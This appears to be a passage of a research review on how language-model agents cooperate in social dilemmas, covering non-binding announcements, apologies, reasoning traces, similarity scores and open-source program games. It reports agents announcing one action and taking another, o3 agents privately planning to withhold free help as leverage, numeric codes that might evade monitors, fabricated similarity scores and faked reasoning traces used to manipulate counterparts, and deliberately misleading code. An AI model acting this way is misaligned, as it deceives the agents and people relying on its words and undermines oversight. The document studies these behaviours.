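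It isn't clear why Llama's agents announced the selfish choice. Although all of them were cooperating, they rated their trust in each other at 1.07 on average, where 1 means that the other agent will definitely defect or lie. They could have learned to take each announcement to mean its opposite, since a message that is false 98% of the time is as informative as one that is true 98% of the time.

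### Who loses in a mixed group

Shi and colleagues also placed one agent among four that ran a different model. The table gives average earnings in the diner's dilemma when the lone agent announced first.

| Lone agent | Four other agents | Lone agent earned | Each of the others earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| **Llama** | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| **GPT-5.2** | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
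| **Claude** | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| **Claude** | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Suppose four agents announce that they will order the cheap dish but treat announcements as non-binding and order the expensive one. A fifth agent believes them and orders the cheap dish. The bill comes to 34, so each pays 6.8. The trusting agent ends up with −1.8 points and the others with 3.2 each. If it had ordered the expensive dish too, all five would have earned 2. By ordering the cheap dish, it loses 3.8 points and each of the others gains 1.2.

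Llama's losses are what one would expect if the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one in about a third of rounds with GPT-5.2 agents and about half with Claude agents. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, although Llama could see what the others had done. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, lowered Llama's earnings further (0.23 and −0.10).

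Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. That would explain why Llama didn't benefit from hearing more announcements, but two other results fit less well. In all-Llama groups, the agents ordered the cheap dish although everyone had announced the expensive one, so Llama may tend to order cheaply whatever it hears. Llama's orders also matched Claude's announcements only 55% of the time, while Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. Under either explanation, a cooperative agent does worse when it can't tell that its partners won't cooperate.

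Claude and GPT-5.2 exploited each other no more than copies of the same model did. At first, both announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4, but this meant only that each could predict the other's defection. Their earnings stayed at 2 throughout.

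A payoff gap can arise without exploitation. In the El Farol bar game, a Claude agent that played with four Llama agents and announced first earned 7.4 points on average, while the others earned almost nothing. The Llama agents nearly always stayed home, so Claude had the bar to itself without making them worse off.

### Messages that steady small models

Announcements can also affect how consistently an agent acts from one round to the next. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play four games for ten rounds each, with or without a one-sentence message from each agent before every choice. They used four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Granite 3.3, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3. They described the games in six ways, such as a business or a social interaction.

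Without messages, agents changed their action between rounds 64% of the time. Random choice can't explain this, because an agent that cooperates with a fixed probability p in each round, whatever it did before, changes its action with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The agents were alternating between cooperation and defection. Of the agents running Qwen, 91.5% switched after every round, and in the two games where the researchers checked, partners usually switched together, from mutual cooperation to mutual defection and back.

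The rate of switching fell to 19% with messages. Messages significantly reduced it in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and increased it in five, all with a social or team description. Agents also settled on cooperation more often than on defection.

| Share of rounds in which both cooperated | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 42% | 72% |
| **Chicken** | 48% | 75% |
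| **Stag hunt** | 56% | 83% |
| **Harmony** | 58% | 83% |

In the harmony game, cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does, so an agent doesn't need to know its counterpart's intention. Messages still raised cooperation almost as much as in the prisoner's dilemma, which means reassurance about the counterpart can't fully explain the increase.

To test whether message content mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the text shown to the agent just before its choice. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 13 percentage points compared with no message. Four unrelated sentences, starting with "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7 points. When the researchers presented those sentences as a message from the partner, switching rose by 8 points. Qwen's choices therefore depended on both the presence of text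 and the apparent meaning of the partner's message.

The other models showed less sign of this. Falcon became about as steady after unrelated sentences as after a real message. The latest message made almost no difference for Gemma and Granite. Granite's agents still switched far less in full games with messages than in games without them, perhaps because they responded to their own earlier messages or to the steadier history that built up over the rounds.

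The effect of a message also depended on the partner's last move. After the partner had cooperated, Gemma and Granite were more likely to switch if the next message was about self-interest than if it was about mutual benefit. The opposite was true after the partner had defected. These models seem to have been more likely to switch when a message clashed with what the partner had just done.

Much of the gain in cooperation came from getting models to stop alternating, a pattern that may be specific to small models. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised cooperation by 47 points for Qwen and 27 for Granite, the two models that alternated most, but by about 10 for Gemma and Falcon. Messages would raise cooperation less in larger models that don't alternate.

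### Sending numbers instead of words

If agents could signal their intentions in a code, people monitoring their messages might not notice. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) let agents communicate only by sending ten numbers, and compared this with plain English, random numbers and silence. They used a 2024 version of GPT-4o and told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish.

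In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, 0 and 1 made up 82% of the decimal numbers that agents sent, probably because both appear in the game's payoffs. The numbers did little for cooperation. In the last round of repeated dilemmas, pairs with at least one selfish agent cooperated more if they could use English, but not if they could send numbers. In one-off dilemmas, English raised cooperation between two selfish agents but lowered it when one agent was cooperative and the other selfish. Two cooperative agents always cooperated in the repeated games, whatever they could send. More recent models might develop more useful codes.

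### Apologies after a defection

An agent that has just defected can apologize, which usually implies that it intends to behave better. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano et al., 2026) tested four newer models in the prisoner's dilemma, pairing each with a copy of itself. The researchers told both agents how the last round had supposedly gone. Each agent could then apologize in at most 30 words, saw whether the other had apologized, and chose its next action. In a second experiment, an agent that apologized could also offer to take over some of the other agent's penalty points as compensation.

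The table covers cases where the first agent defected against a cooperator and then apologized. The first two columns come from the experiment without compensation.

| | First agent then cooperated | Its counterpart then cooperated | Both cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 96% | 66% | 29 of 29 cases |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 99% | 46% | 8 of 8 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 73% | 76% | 3 of 14 |
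| **Mistral Large 3** | 48% | 21% | 1 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed their apologies with cooperation, but the counterparts they had exploited often still defected, even though they were running the same model and could have predicted its next move from their own behavior. Compensation may have convinced these counterparts to cooperate, since both agents cooperated whenever one of these two models paid it. But the agents chose whether to pay, so the most cooperative ones may simply have paid more often.

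Cooperation was more common when Claude apologized, but not when it paid compensation. After defecting on a cooperator, Claude's agents cooperated 73% of the time if they apologized and 41% if they didn't. In the second experiment, both agents cooperated in 9 of 16 cases when Claude apologized without paying, compared with 3 of 14 when it paid.

An apology from Mistral could even be a sign that it would defect. After both agents had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologized and 94% if it didn't. It also apologized when it had been the victim. In all 30 such cases without information about earlier rounds, both agents apologized and then defected. The reasons agents gave for apologizing were no more reliable. After defecting on a cooperator, Claude and Mistral both often said they wanted to repair trust, but mutual cooperation followed in about 74% of those cases for Claude and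 23% for Mistral.

Ufeoshi and colleagues warn against treating every mismatch between words and actions as deception. In one exchange, two Claude agents agreed to cooperate from then on by both choosing option A, which was actually the option to defect. Both then chose A as agreed.

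## AI agents that read each other's reasoning

An agent that announces a plan or apologizes chooses what its counterpart sees. Its reasoning trace could reveal much more, including plans it did not mean to share.

Agents today can usually work together without showing each other their traces. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) presented Google's open standard for connecting agents from different companies, which launched with more than 50 partners. An agent publishes a card describing what it can do, another agent sends it a task, and the two exchange messages until the work is done. They don't have to share memory, tools or context. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this "opaque execution" and extends it to an agent's thoughts and plans.

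The protocol's developers cite security and the protection of intellectual property as reasons for this opacity. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists privacy as a benefit, since agents can collaborate without revealing their memory or proprietary logic. These are good reasons for the company that owns an agent, especially if the agent bargains and its reasoning trace contains a client's negotiating limit. But opacity also prevents a counterpart from seeing whether the agent intends to help. The agent can still describe its reasoning in an ordinary message, but the counterpart can't check that description against the reasoning itself.

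### What a counterpart could learn

In their private reasoning, some agents explicitly plan to withhold help they could give at no loss to themselves. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, had ten agents running the same model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece was free, the sender kept a copy, and the prompt instructed every agent to maximize the group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for pieces, sending them and submitting the results. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, those running Claude Sonnet 4 completed 132, and those running OpenAI's o3 completed only 34.

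To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered all requests, o3's agents reached 95% of the program's total. When the system made the requests and the agents only had to answer, they reached 15%. The agents could do the work but didn't send what others needed.

Every agent wrote private thoughts before acting in each round. Yadav and colleagues classified 39.3% of o3's thoughts as explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with 0.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything.

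Ben's agent can't tell from silence alone whether the other agent has refused, has overlooked the request or is holding out for a trade. If it could have read that second thought, it would have learned that sending its own piece first might get a reply, and sending is free. Nobody tested this, because the thoughts stayed private. But o3's agents did respond to incentives. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of what a task paid, nearly tripled the number of tasks they completed.

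Private thoughts are less useful for predicting whether an agent can help. Only 0.3% of the GPT-4.1-mini agents' thoughts included plans to withhold information, yet these agents completed just 12 tasks, mostly because they were bad at the work.

In bargaining, a trace could also reveal what the agent knows. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a supplier with a cost of 30 per unit sold to a retailer who resold at 60. Only the retailer knew whether expected demand was 80 units or 40. If demand follows a bell curve with their standard deviation of 10, the best order creates a total gain of about 2,160 when demand is high and 960 when it is low. A supplier who read the retailer's trace would know which gain was available.

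That wouldn't necessarily hurt the buyer. Suppose the seller takes half of the gain it believes there is. A buyer who admits to high demand orders 80 units and earns about 1,080. If it pretends that demand is low, it gets only 40 units and earns about 720. The buyer earns more by pretending only if the seller takes more than 80% of the gain. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, sellers took 60% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 30% with Alibaba's. At these shares, buyers had little reason to hide high demand, unless sellers who knew about it would have demanded a larger share.

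A reasoning trace can also expose mistakes. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. An agent that saw its counterpart's faulty calculation could correct it or take advantage of it.

The agents in these negotiations saw only each other's offers and accompanying messages, and the messages affected who gained. When Liang and Xu let the agents send only numbers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini, while results for Google's two stronger models shifted in the seller's favor. An agent's messages may also contradict its reasoning. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiment, the Claude seller claimed that a profitable offer was below its cost. A buyer that could read the seller's reasoning would have known the claim was false.

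### Cooperating with an agent that thinks alike

An agent may also learn from a trace how similar its counterpart's thinking is to its own. If Ana and Ben give the same model the same prompt, their agents will usually choose the same action, so an agent that decides to defect has reason to expect its counterpart to defect too. This similarity is irrelevant in the usual analysis of the prisoner's dilemma, because Ana's choice has no effect on Ben's.

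Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. In the dilemma used so far, these are 5, 3 and 1. Suppose both agents are about to cooperate, and Ana's agent considers defecting instead. It believes that Ben's agent would make the same switch with probability b and would otherwise still cooperate. Switching is worth bP + (1 − b)T, so Ana's agent keeps cooperating when

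R ≥ bP + (1 − b)T, which gives b ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Cooperating is worth 3 points. Switching is worth 3.4 if b is 0.4 and 2.2 if b is 0.7, so the agent does better to switch in the first case and cooperate in the second.

This threshold assumes that the agent switches completely or not at all. The agent could also defect with some probability, which its counterpart might copy. At b = 1/2, an agent that defects half the time expects 3.125 points, slightly more than it gets from cooperating. The threshold rises to 2/3 if cooperating must do at least as well as defecting with any probability.

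People disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. Ana's agent can't influence Ben's, so causal decision theory recommends that it defect, however similar the two agents are.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how nine models respond when told that the other agent has the same information and that its decision-making is similar to their own by a given percentage, from 0% to 100%. The payoffs were 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. With these payoffs, the threshold is 1/2 whether or not partial switches are possible.

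Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. With one, six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and they reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but went back to defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. Each figure comes from only ten answers, so small differences mean little.

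The six models that cooperated seem to have done so out of self-interest. A model classified their reasoning as nearly always discussing their own payoff and rarely the joint total. Arguments that similar agents will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose. The models also responded to changes in the payoffs roughly as one would expect of agents that calculate. When Kundu and colleagues made cooperation more valuable, which lowered the threshold to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%.

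The models also had to guess what a counterpart would do if it didn't match their choice. Most often they assumed it would defect, whereas the derivation above assumes it would cooperate. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2 under both assumptions, so the experiment can't show which one the models relied on. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold would fall to 1/3 if an unmatched counterpart always defected.

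Cooperation was harder to sustain in a group. In a three-player public goods game, only Gemini contributed at high rates once the similarity score reached 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time. An agent that is 50% similar to each of two others can expect both to match its choice only a quarter of the time, if their choices are otherwise independent.

### Scores that mean nothing

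A similarity score should matter only if it helps predict what the counterpart will do in the game. Kundu and colleagues therefore told five of the models which test the score came from. Some tests were plausibly relevant, such as moral dilemmas or questions about decision theory, and one asked about everyday interests. The source made little difference to how much the models cooperated.

In two of the tests, the score depended only on chance. An outside process generated a series of die rolls or coin tosses for each agent, and the score measured how often the two series matched. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more when the score was higher. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized the scores as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated at a score of 100%. In the earlier experiment, three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

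The prompt's wording also affected cooperation. When it described how different the agents were instead of how similar (for example, 30% different instead of 70% similar), Claude always defected, and Gemma defected unless the difference was zero.

An agent that plans to defect could exploit this by supplying a false score. If its counterpart believes the score and cooperates, the defector gets 3 points instead of 1 and the counterpart gets nothing. Such a score looks like a measurement but is cheap talk. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated scores could manipulate agents in real use.

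Changing one word in the description of the counterpart can have a similar effect. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put models in a simulated workplace where each running copy had to earn credits to pay for its upkeep or be shut down. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted shutdown in return for 10,000 extra credits for another copy if the prompt called that copy its "continuation", but almost never if the prompt called it a "fork". The descriptions were otherwise identical, and in both cases the other copy shared Sol's entire history.

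### Judging similarity from answers and explanations

Agents could judge similarity themselves instead of relying on somebody else's score. Kundu and colleagues had the five models answer 150 questions from each of four tests. In one version, the score was the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer. In the other versions, each model read the other's answers, its explanations or both, and estimated how similar they were. It didn't see its own answers and didn't know anyone would use the estimate. The models then played the dilemma knowing only the score.

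The table shows how often they cooperated. With these payoffs, that share equals the average payoff minus 1.

| Test | Share of matching answers | Model read answers | Model read explanations | Model read both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert-level exam** | 2% | 41% | 57% | 62% |
| **Decision theory** | 43% | 71% | 62% | 55% |
| **Personality** | 71% | 40% | 80% | 63% |
| **Moral choices** | 73% | 67% | 70% | 73% |

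The gap was largest on the exam, where the models' answers differed so much that scores based on matching answers led to almost no cooperation. But when models read each other's answers and explanations, they judged themselves to be very similar and cooperated 62% of the time. Explanations usually made models seem more alike than answers did, perhaps because language models explain themselves in much the same way whatever they conclude. People in the hiring experiment also relied more on an adviser when they could see its reasoning, even when it lacked the most important information.

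More cooperation doesn't necessarily mean that the models judged well. The 80% in the table would result if GPT-5.4 mini always defected, as it did in the first experiment, and the other four always cooperated. In that case, if each model had met all five, including a copy of itself, GPT-5.4 mini would have averaged 2.6 points and the others 1.6. Scores based on explanations would then have raised the group's earnings but left the other four models open to exploitation by GPT-5.4 mini.

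### Reasoning shown after every round

Unlike Kundu and colleagues, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) let players read each other's reasoning in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*. They paired 23 models with publicly available weights in all 276 possible combinations, including each model with itself. Over five rounds of a public goods game, the two players contributed money to a pot that grew by 30% before they split it equally, so each dollar contributed returned 65 cents to each player. After every round, each player saw the other's choice and reasoning.

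The researchers separately measured how similarly two models represent the same texts internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each player's final wealth in the public goods game was estimated to be about 35% higher at the top of this scale than at the bottom, after adjusting for differences between individual models. In a game where players had to divide a dollar without demanding too much, the difference was about 30%. The gap between the two players' choices didn't explain either result, so similar models weren't doing better just because they chose similar numbers.

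Reading each other's reasoning might have helped similar models understand one another, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because every player in these two games saw their partner's reasoning. In a word-guessing game where players saw no reasoning, similarity was associated with an even larger improvement. Similar models evidently can coordinate without seeing each other's reasoning, although guessing a word is quite unlike contributing money.

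None of the experiments described here randomly assigned agents to see or not see a counterpart's reasoning before they chose. We therefore don't know how much seeing that reasoning changes cooperation. A direct test would keep the models and payoffs the same and show some agents the full reasoning trace, others an ordinary message, and others nothing.

### From reasoning to action

A reasoning trace is useful to a counterpart only if it predicts what the agent will do. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, checked this in poker by testing separately whether agents carried out their stated decisions and whether those decisions followed from their reasoning.

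The agents almost always did what they had decided. When they had to state their decision on a separate line before acting, their action contradicted it 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program instead tried to find the decision in free-flowing text, the apparent mismatch rate was 26% for Claude and 22% for Gemini. The program often picked an option that the agent had mentioned but rejected. A counterpart that skims a trace could make the same mistake.

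The decisions followed less reliably from the reasoning. In another test, agents had to write down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed to justify a bet, a rule for comparing the two and their decision. For example, if the pot holds 50 chips and a player must add 10 to stay in, the player needs at least a 10/60 chance of winning, or 16.7%. In one case, Claude estimated its chance at 42% when it needed 16.7%. Its rule was to raise whenever its estimate exceeded the required chance by more than 5 percentage points, but it only called, explaining that its hand was marginal.

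Claude misapplied the rule in this way in 11.3% of its decisions, and DeepSeek did so in 3.1%. Of Claude's errors, 99.5% were too cautious. Telling Claude to apply the rule mechanically cut its error rate by about half. Someone who predicted Claude's moves from its numbers would therefore do worse than someone who read its last line, unless they knew about its caution.

The low mismatch between decision and action is less reassuring in a social dilemma. Wang's agents stated their decision in the same reply as the action, and no opponent could read it, so they had no time to change their minds and nobody to mislead. Shi and colleagues' agents made public announcements before acting, and they often planned from the start to do something other than what they announced.

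### Motives that a summary leaves out

An agent's reasoning trace may be enough to predict its next action and still omit the reason for it. This omission matters to a counterpart who wants to know whether the agent will keep cooperating when circumstances change. For example, an agent that helps only to protect its reputation may stop when nobody is watching.

Perrault and Wilder looked for such omissions by changing one fact in the prompt and comparing the change in behavior with the reasons the models gave. In some runs, they told the model that future partners would learn of its choices. In others, they told it that the other agent spent its spare credits on video games. Suppose a model gives up pleasant tasks for another agent 30% of the time in private and 50% in public. If 15 of those 20 extra percentage points come from responses that mention reputation, the stated reasons account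 for three-quarters of the change.

By this measure, GLM 5.3's full trace usually included the motive behind its shifts. But the model treated the video-game player differently when sharing out pleasant tasks, and the trace didn't clearly give the person's gaming as the reason. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning and the short rationale that every model had to give. This text understated or barely mentioned several of Sol's shifts. Fable's text was more informative but also missed some shifts. Without the full traces, we can't tell whether the motive was missing from the models' reasoning or only from the summaries.

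Models can also leave out facts they have just read. When the prompt stated that they were taking part in an evaluation, GLM mentioned an evaluation or test in 46% of its responses and Fable in 29%. Sol did so in only 4 of 400 responses across all settings. A counterpart therefore can't conclude that something played no part in a decision just because the text doesn't mention it.

### When the writer knows who is reading

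The private thoughts in Yadav and colleagues' experiment were revealing partly because no counterpart could read them. An agent that knows its counterpart will read its reasoning trace has a reason to write one that invites cooperation, just as people checked the cost of helping less often when observers could see whether they checked. Without some check on where the text came from, a line such as "I will cooperate because we both gain" is no more credible than an announcement.

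Take the earlier example in which Ana cooperates only if she is at least 50% confident in her counterpart, and truthful disclosure lets her cooperate with the 40% who intend to cooperate. If a share f of the defectors write cooperative traces, the chance that a cooperative trace is honest is

0.4/(0.4 + 0.6f).

If half of the defectors fake a cooperative trace, an agent whose trace looks cooperative has a 57% chance of cooperating, and Ana still cooperates with every such agent, including the defectors. If more than two-thirds of the defectors fake one, the chance falls below 50% and she cooperates with nobody, not even the honest cooperators.

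This can happen without any agent intending to deceive. If developers train agents on their payoffs against counterparts that read their reasoning traces, training could favor whatever text wins cooperation, whether or not it is accurate. Agents could also learn to imitate how their counterparts reason in order to seem similar. The models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment had no such incentive, because they were not told when they answered the test questions that their explanations would affect a later game.

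A reasoning trace is harder to fake when the agent needs it to solve a difficult problem, because some of the real work has to appear in it. Choosing whether to cooperate in a simple game takes hardly any work, so a model could decide without writing down its true reason. An owner could also let the agent reason in private and show the counterpart a more flattering version. To rule that out, the counterpart would need proof that it was reading the complete trace behind the action. Even a complete trace wouldn't stop the agent from changing its mind afterwards.

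## Strategies that are open to inspection and binding

An agent can change its mind after its counterpart reads its reasoning, unless the text the counterpart reads determines the agent's action. Suppose Ana and Ben each send a computer program to a shared server. The server gives each program the other's code, runs both and carries out the actions they output. Ana's code is then a commitment, an arrangement that makes her act as she said she would. Ben may misunderstand the code, but Ana can't show him one program and run another. Game theorists call this an open-source game.

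### A program that cooperates only with its copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The paper's program for the prisoner's dilemma compares its own code with its opponent's. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. McAfee and Howard had described the same program in the 1980s, as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes.

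Suppose Ana submits this program in the earlier dilemma, where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the lone cooperator gets 0.

| Ben submits | Ana's program | Ben's program | Ben earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An exact copy** | cooperates | cooperates | 3 |
| **"Always defect"** | defects | defects | 1 |
| **"Always cooperate"** | defects | cooperates | 0 |
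| **A copy with one added comment** | defects | defects | 1 |

In the ordinary dilemma, Ben could switch to defection and earn 5, because Ana's action would stay the same. Here, any change to his program makes hers defect, so he can earn at most 1. He does best by submitting the exact copy, and so does she. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

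Tennenholtz proved that programs can enforce any pair of strategies that gives each player at least 1 point, the amount either can secure by defecting. The resulting bargains can be very unequal. For example, the shared code could make Ana always cooperate and Ben cooperate half the time. Ana would average 1.5 points and Ben 4, yet she would have no reason to change her program, since any other would earn her at most 1.

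The last row of the table shows the main weakness. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even a comment ends cooperation, though a comment is only a note to human readers and doesn't affect what a program does. Two programmers who had the same idea but wrote it differently would each get 1 point instead of 3. Ana's program could instead accept any code on a list, but somebody would have to write the list in advance.

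### Proving or simulating what the opponent will do

A more robust program would look at what its opponent's code does instead of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents one called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

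Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though their rule looks circular, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate, and they do. This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages.

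FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, earning 3 points when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered that a flaw, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it defects against programs that always cooperate.

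The other approach is to run the opponent's code to see what it does. If both programs try this, Ana's simulates Ben's, which simulates Ana's, and so on forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem with a program that has a small chance of cooperating outright and otherwise copies what its opponent does against it, much like tit-for-tat. If that chance is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average, and two such programs always cooperate. A program that always defects against this one earns 5 points in 5% of games and 1 point in the rest, for an average of 1.2, when it could earn 3 by cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that such programs treat two opponents alike if they act alike, so adding a comment to an opponent's code makes no difference.

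It is hard to prove how an arbitrary program will behave, especially if its programmer wants to mislead. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that analyzing opponents' code worked so badly in an open tournament in 2013 that the top three programs ignored the code and played randomly.

### Language models that write and read programs

Language models may be able to judge code that is too complicated for a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they scrambled every name in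 the code. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict. The test did not cover how a strategy treats a defector, which a conditional cooperator also needs to know.

In the main experiment, pairs of agents running the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that could read each other's code. The programs played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a game of collecting colored coins, in which a player loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of the player's color. Each agent then saw the other's program and the results, and wrote a new program. Each run had ten such stages, and the researchers did ten runs for each pairing.

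The researchers told one group of agents to maximize their score, a second group (the cooperative agents) to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third (the deceptive agents) to use deception where it helped. All three types generally earned the most against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found that cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses against the opponent's previous program. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead.

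Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the types that earned more became more common. In the coin game, agents that simply maximized their score took over regardless of the starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents.

It isn't clear how much of the cooperation depended on readable code, because the experiment compared agents with different goals and didn't compare readable code with hidden code. Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents turned to simple variants of tit-for-tat, which need only the opponent's past moves. But the agents themselves kept reacting to each other's programs between stages, since the judge rated only 9.9% of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The commitments were also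 short, because an agent could replace its program after every ten rounds.

### Strategies in plain language

Glass uses plain English instead of code. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each strategy is a short text that everyone can read. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally with a recipient or takes all of it, and the recipient has no say. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' texts and decides what the dictator's text requires. Each of nine strategies plays the dictator once against every strategy, including a copy of itself.

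Glass assumes that each extra unit of money is worth a little less than the one before, with v units worth ln(1 + v) points. The sum is 60 units.

| | Dictator earns | Recipient earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | ln 31 = 3.434 | ln 31 = 3.434 |
| **Take** | ln 61 = 4.111 | 0 |

Sharing costs the dictator 4.111 − 3.434 = 0.677 points and gives the recipient 3.434. The exchange rate between the two is

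3.434/0.677 ≈ 5.07,

so one share received makes up for about five shares given. A player can afford to share with five others if this leads just one more player to share with it. If a unit of money were always worth the same, sharing would cost 30 and bring the recipient 30, and the rate would be only 1.

The next table counts shares given and received, including those between a strategy and its copy.

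| Strategy | Shares with | Given | Received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | cooperators who don't share with takers | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| **Chivalry** | anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | strategies that reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
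| **Universalizability** | strategies whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| **Intelligence** | strategies that respond to the recipient in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| **Generous** | everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| **Selfish** | nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

All seven conditional strategies beat the two unconditional ones. Selfish saved 0.677 points each time it took the money, but only Generous shared with it. Generous did better than Selfish, although three of the conditional strategies took from it because it shared unconditionally. Mirror gave five more shares than Cooperation coalition and received one more, which put it 0.05 points ahead.

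That lead depends on the pool of strategies. If a second copy of Generous entered, Mirror would lose 0.677 points by sharing with it, while the coalition would take from it and win by 0.63. Glass points out that no strategy can be best against every possible opponent, because somebody could always write an opponent that recognizes it and singles it out.

Even well-meaning strategies that can read each other may fail to cooperate. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous shares with takers, while Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry therefore take from each other, though each shares with several other cooperators.

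The model also has to decide cases that the texts leave open. When Mirror meets its copy, both sharing and taking fit the rule. Claude chose sharing, and in a related case it explained this by comparing Mirror to tit-for-tat. If Claude had chosen taking against the copy, Mirror would have scored 56.3 and dropped to a tie for third place. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Claude Opus on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively, so the results don't depend much on which of these models carries out the strategies.

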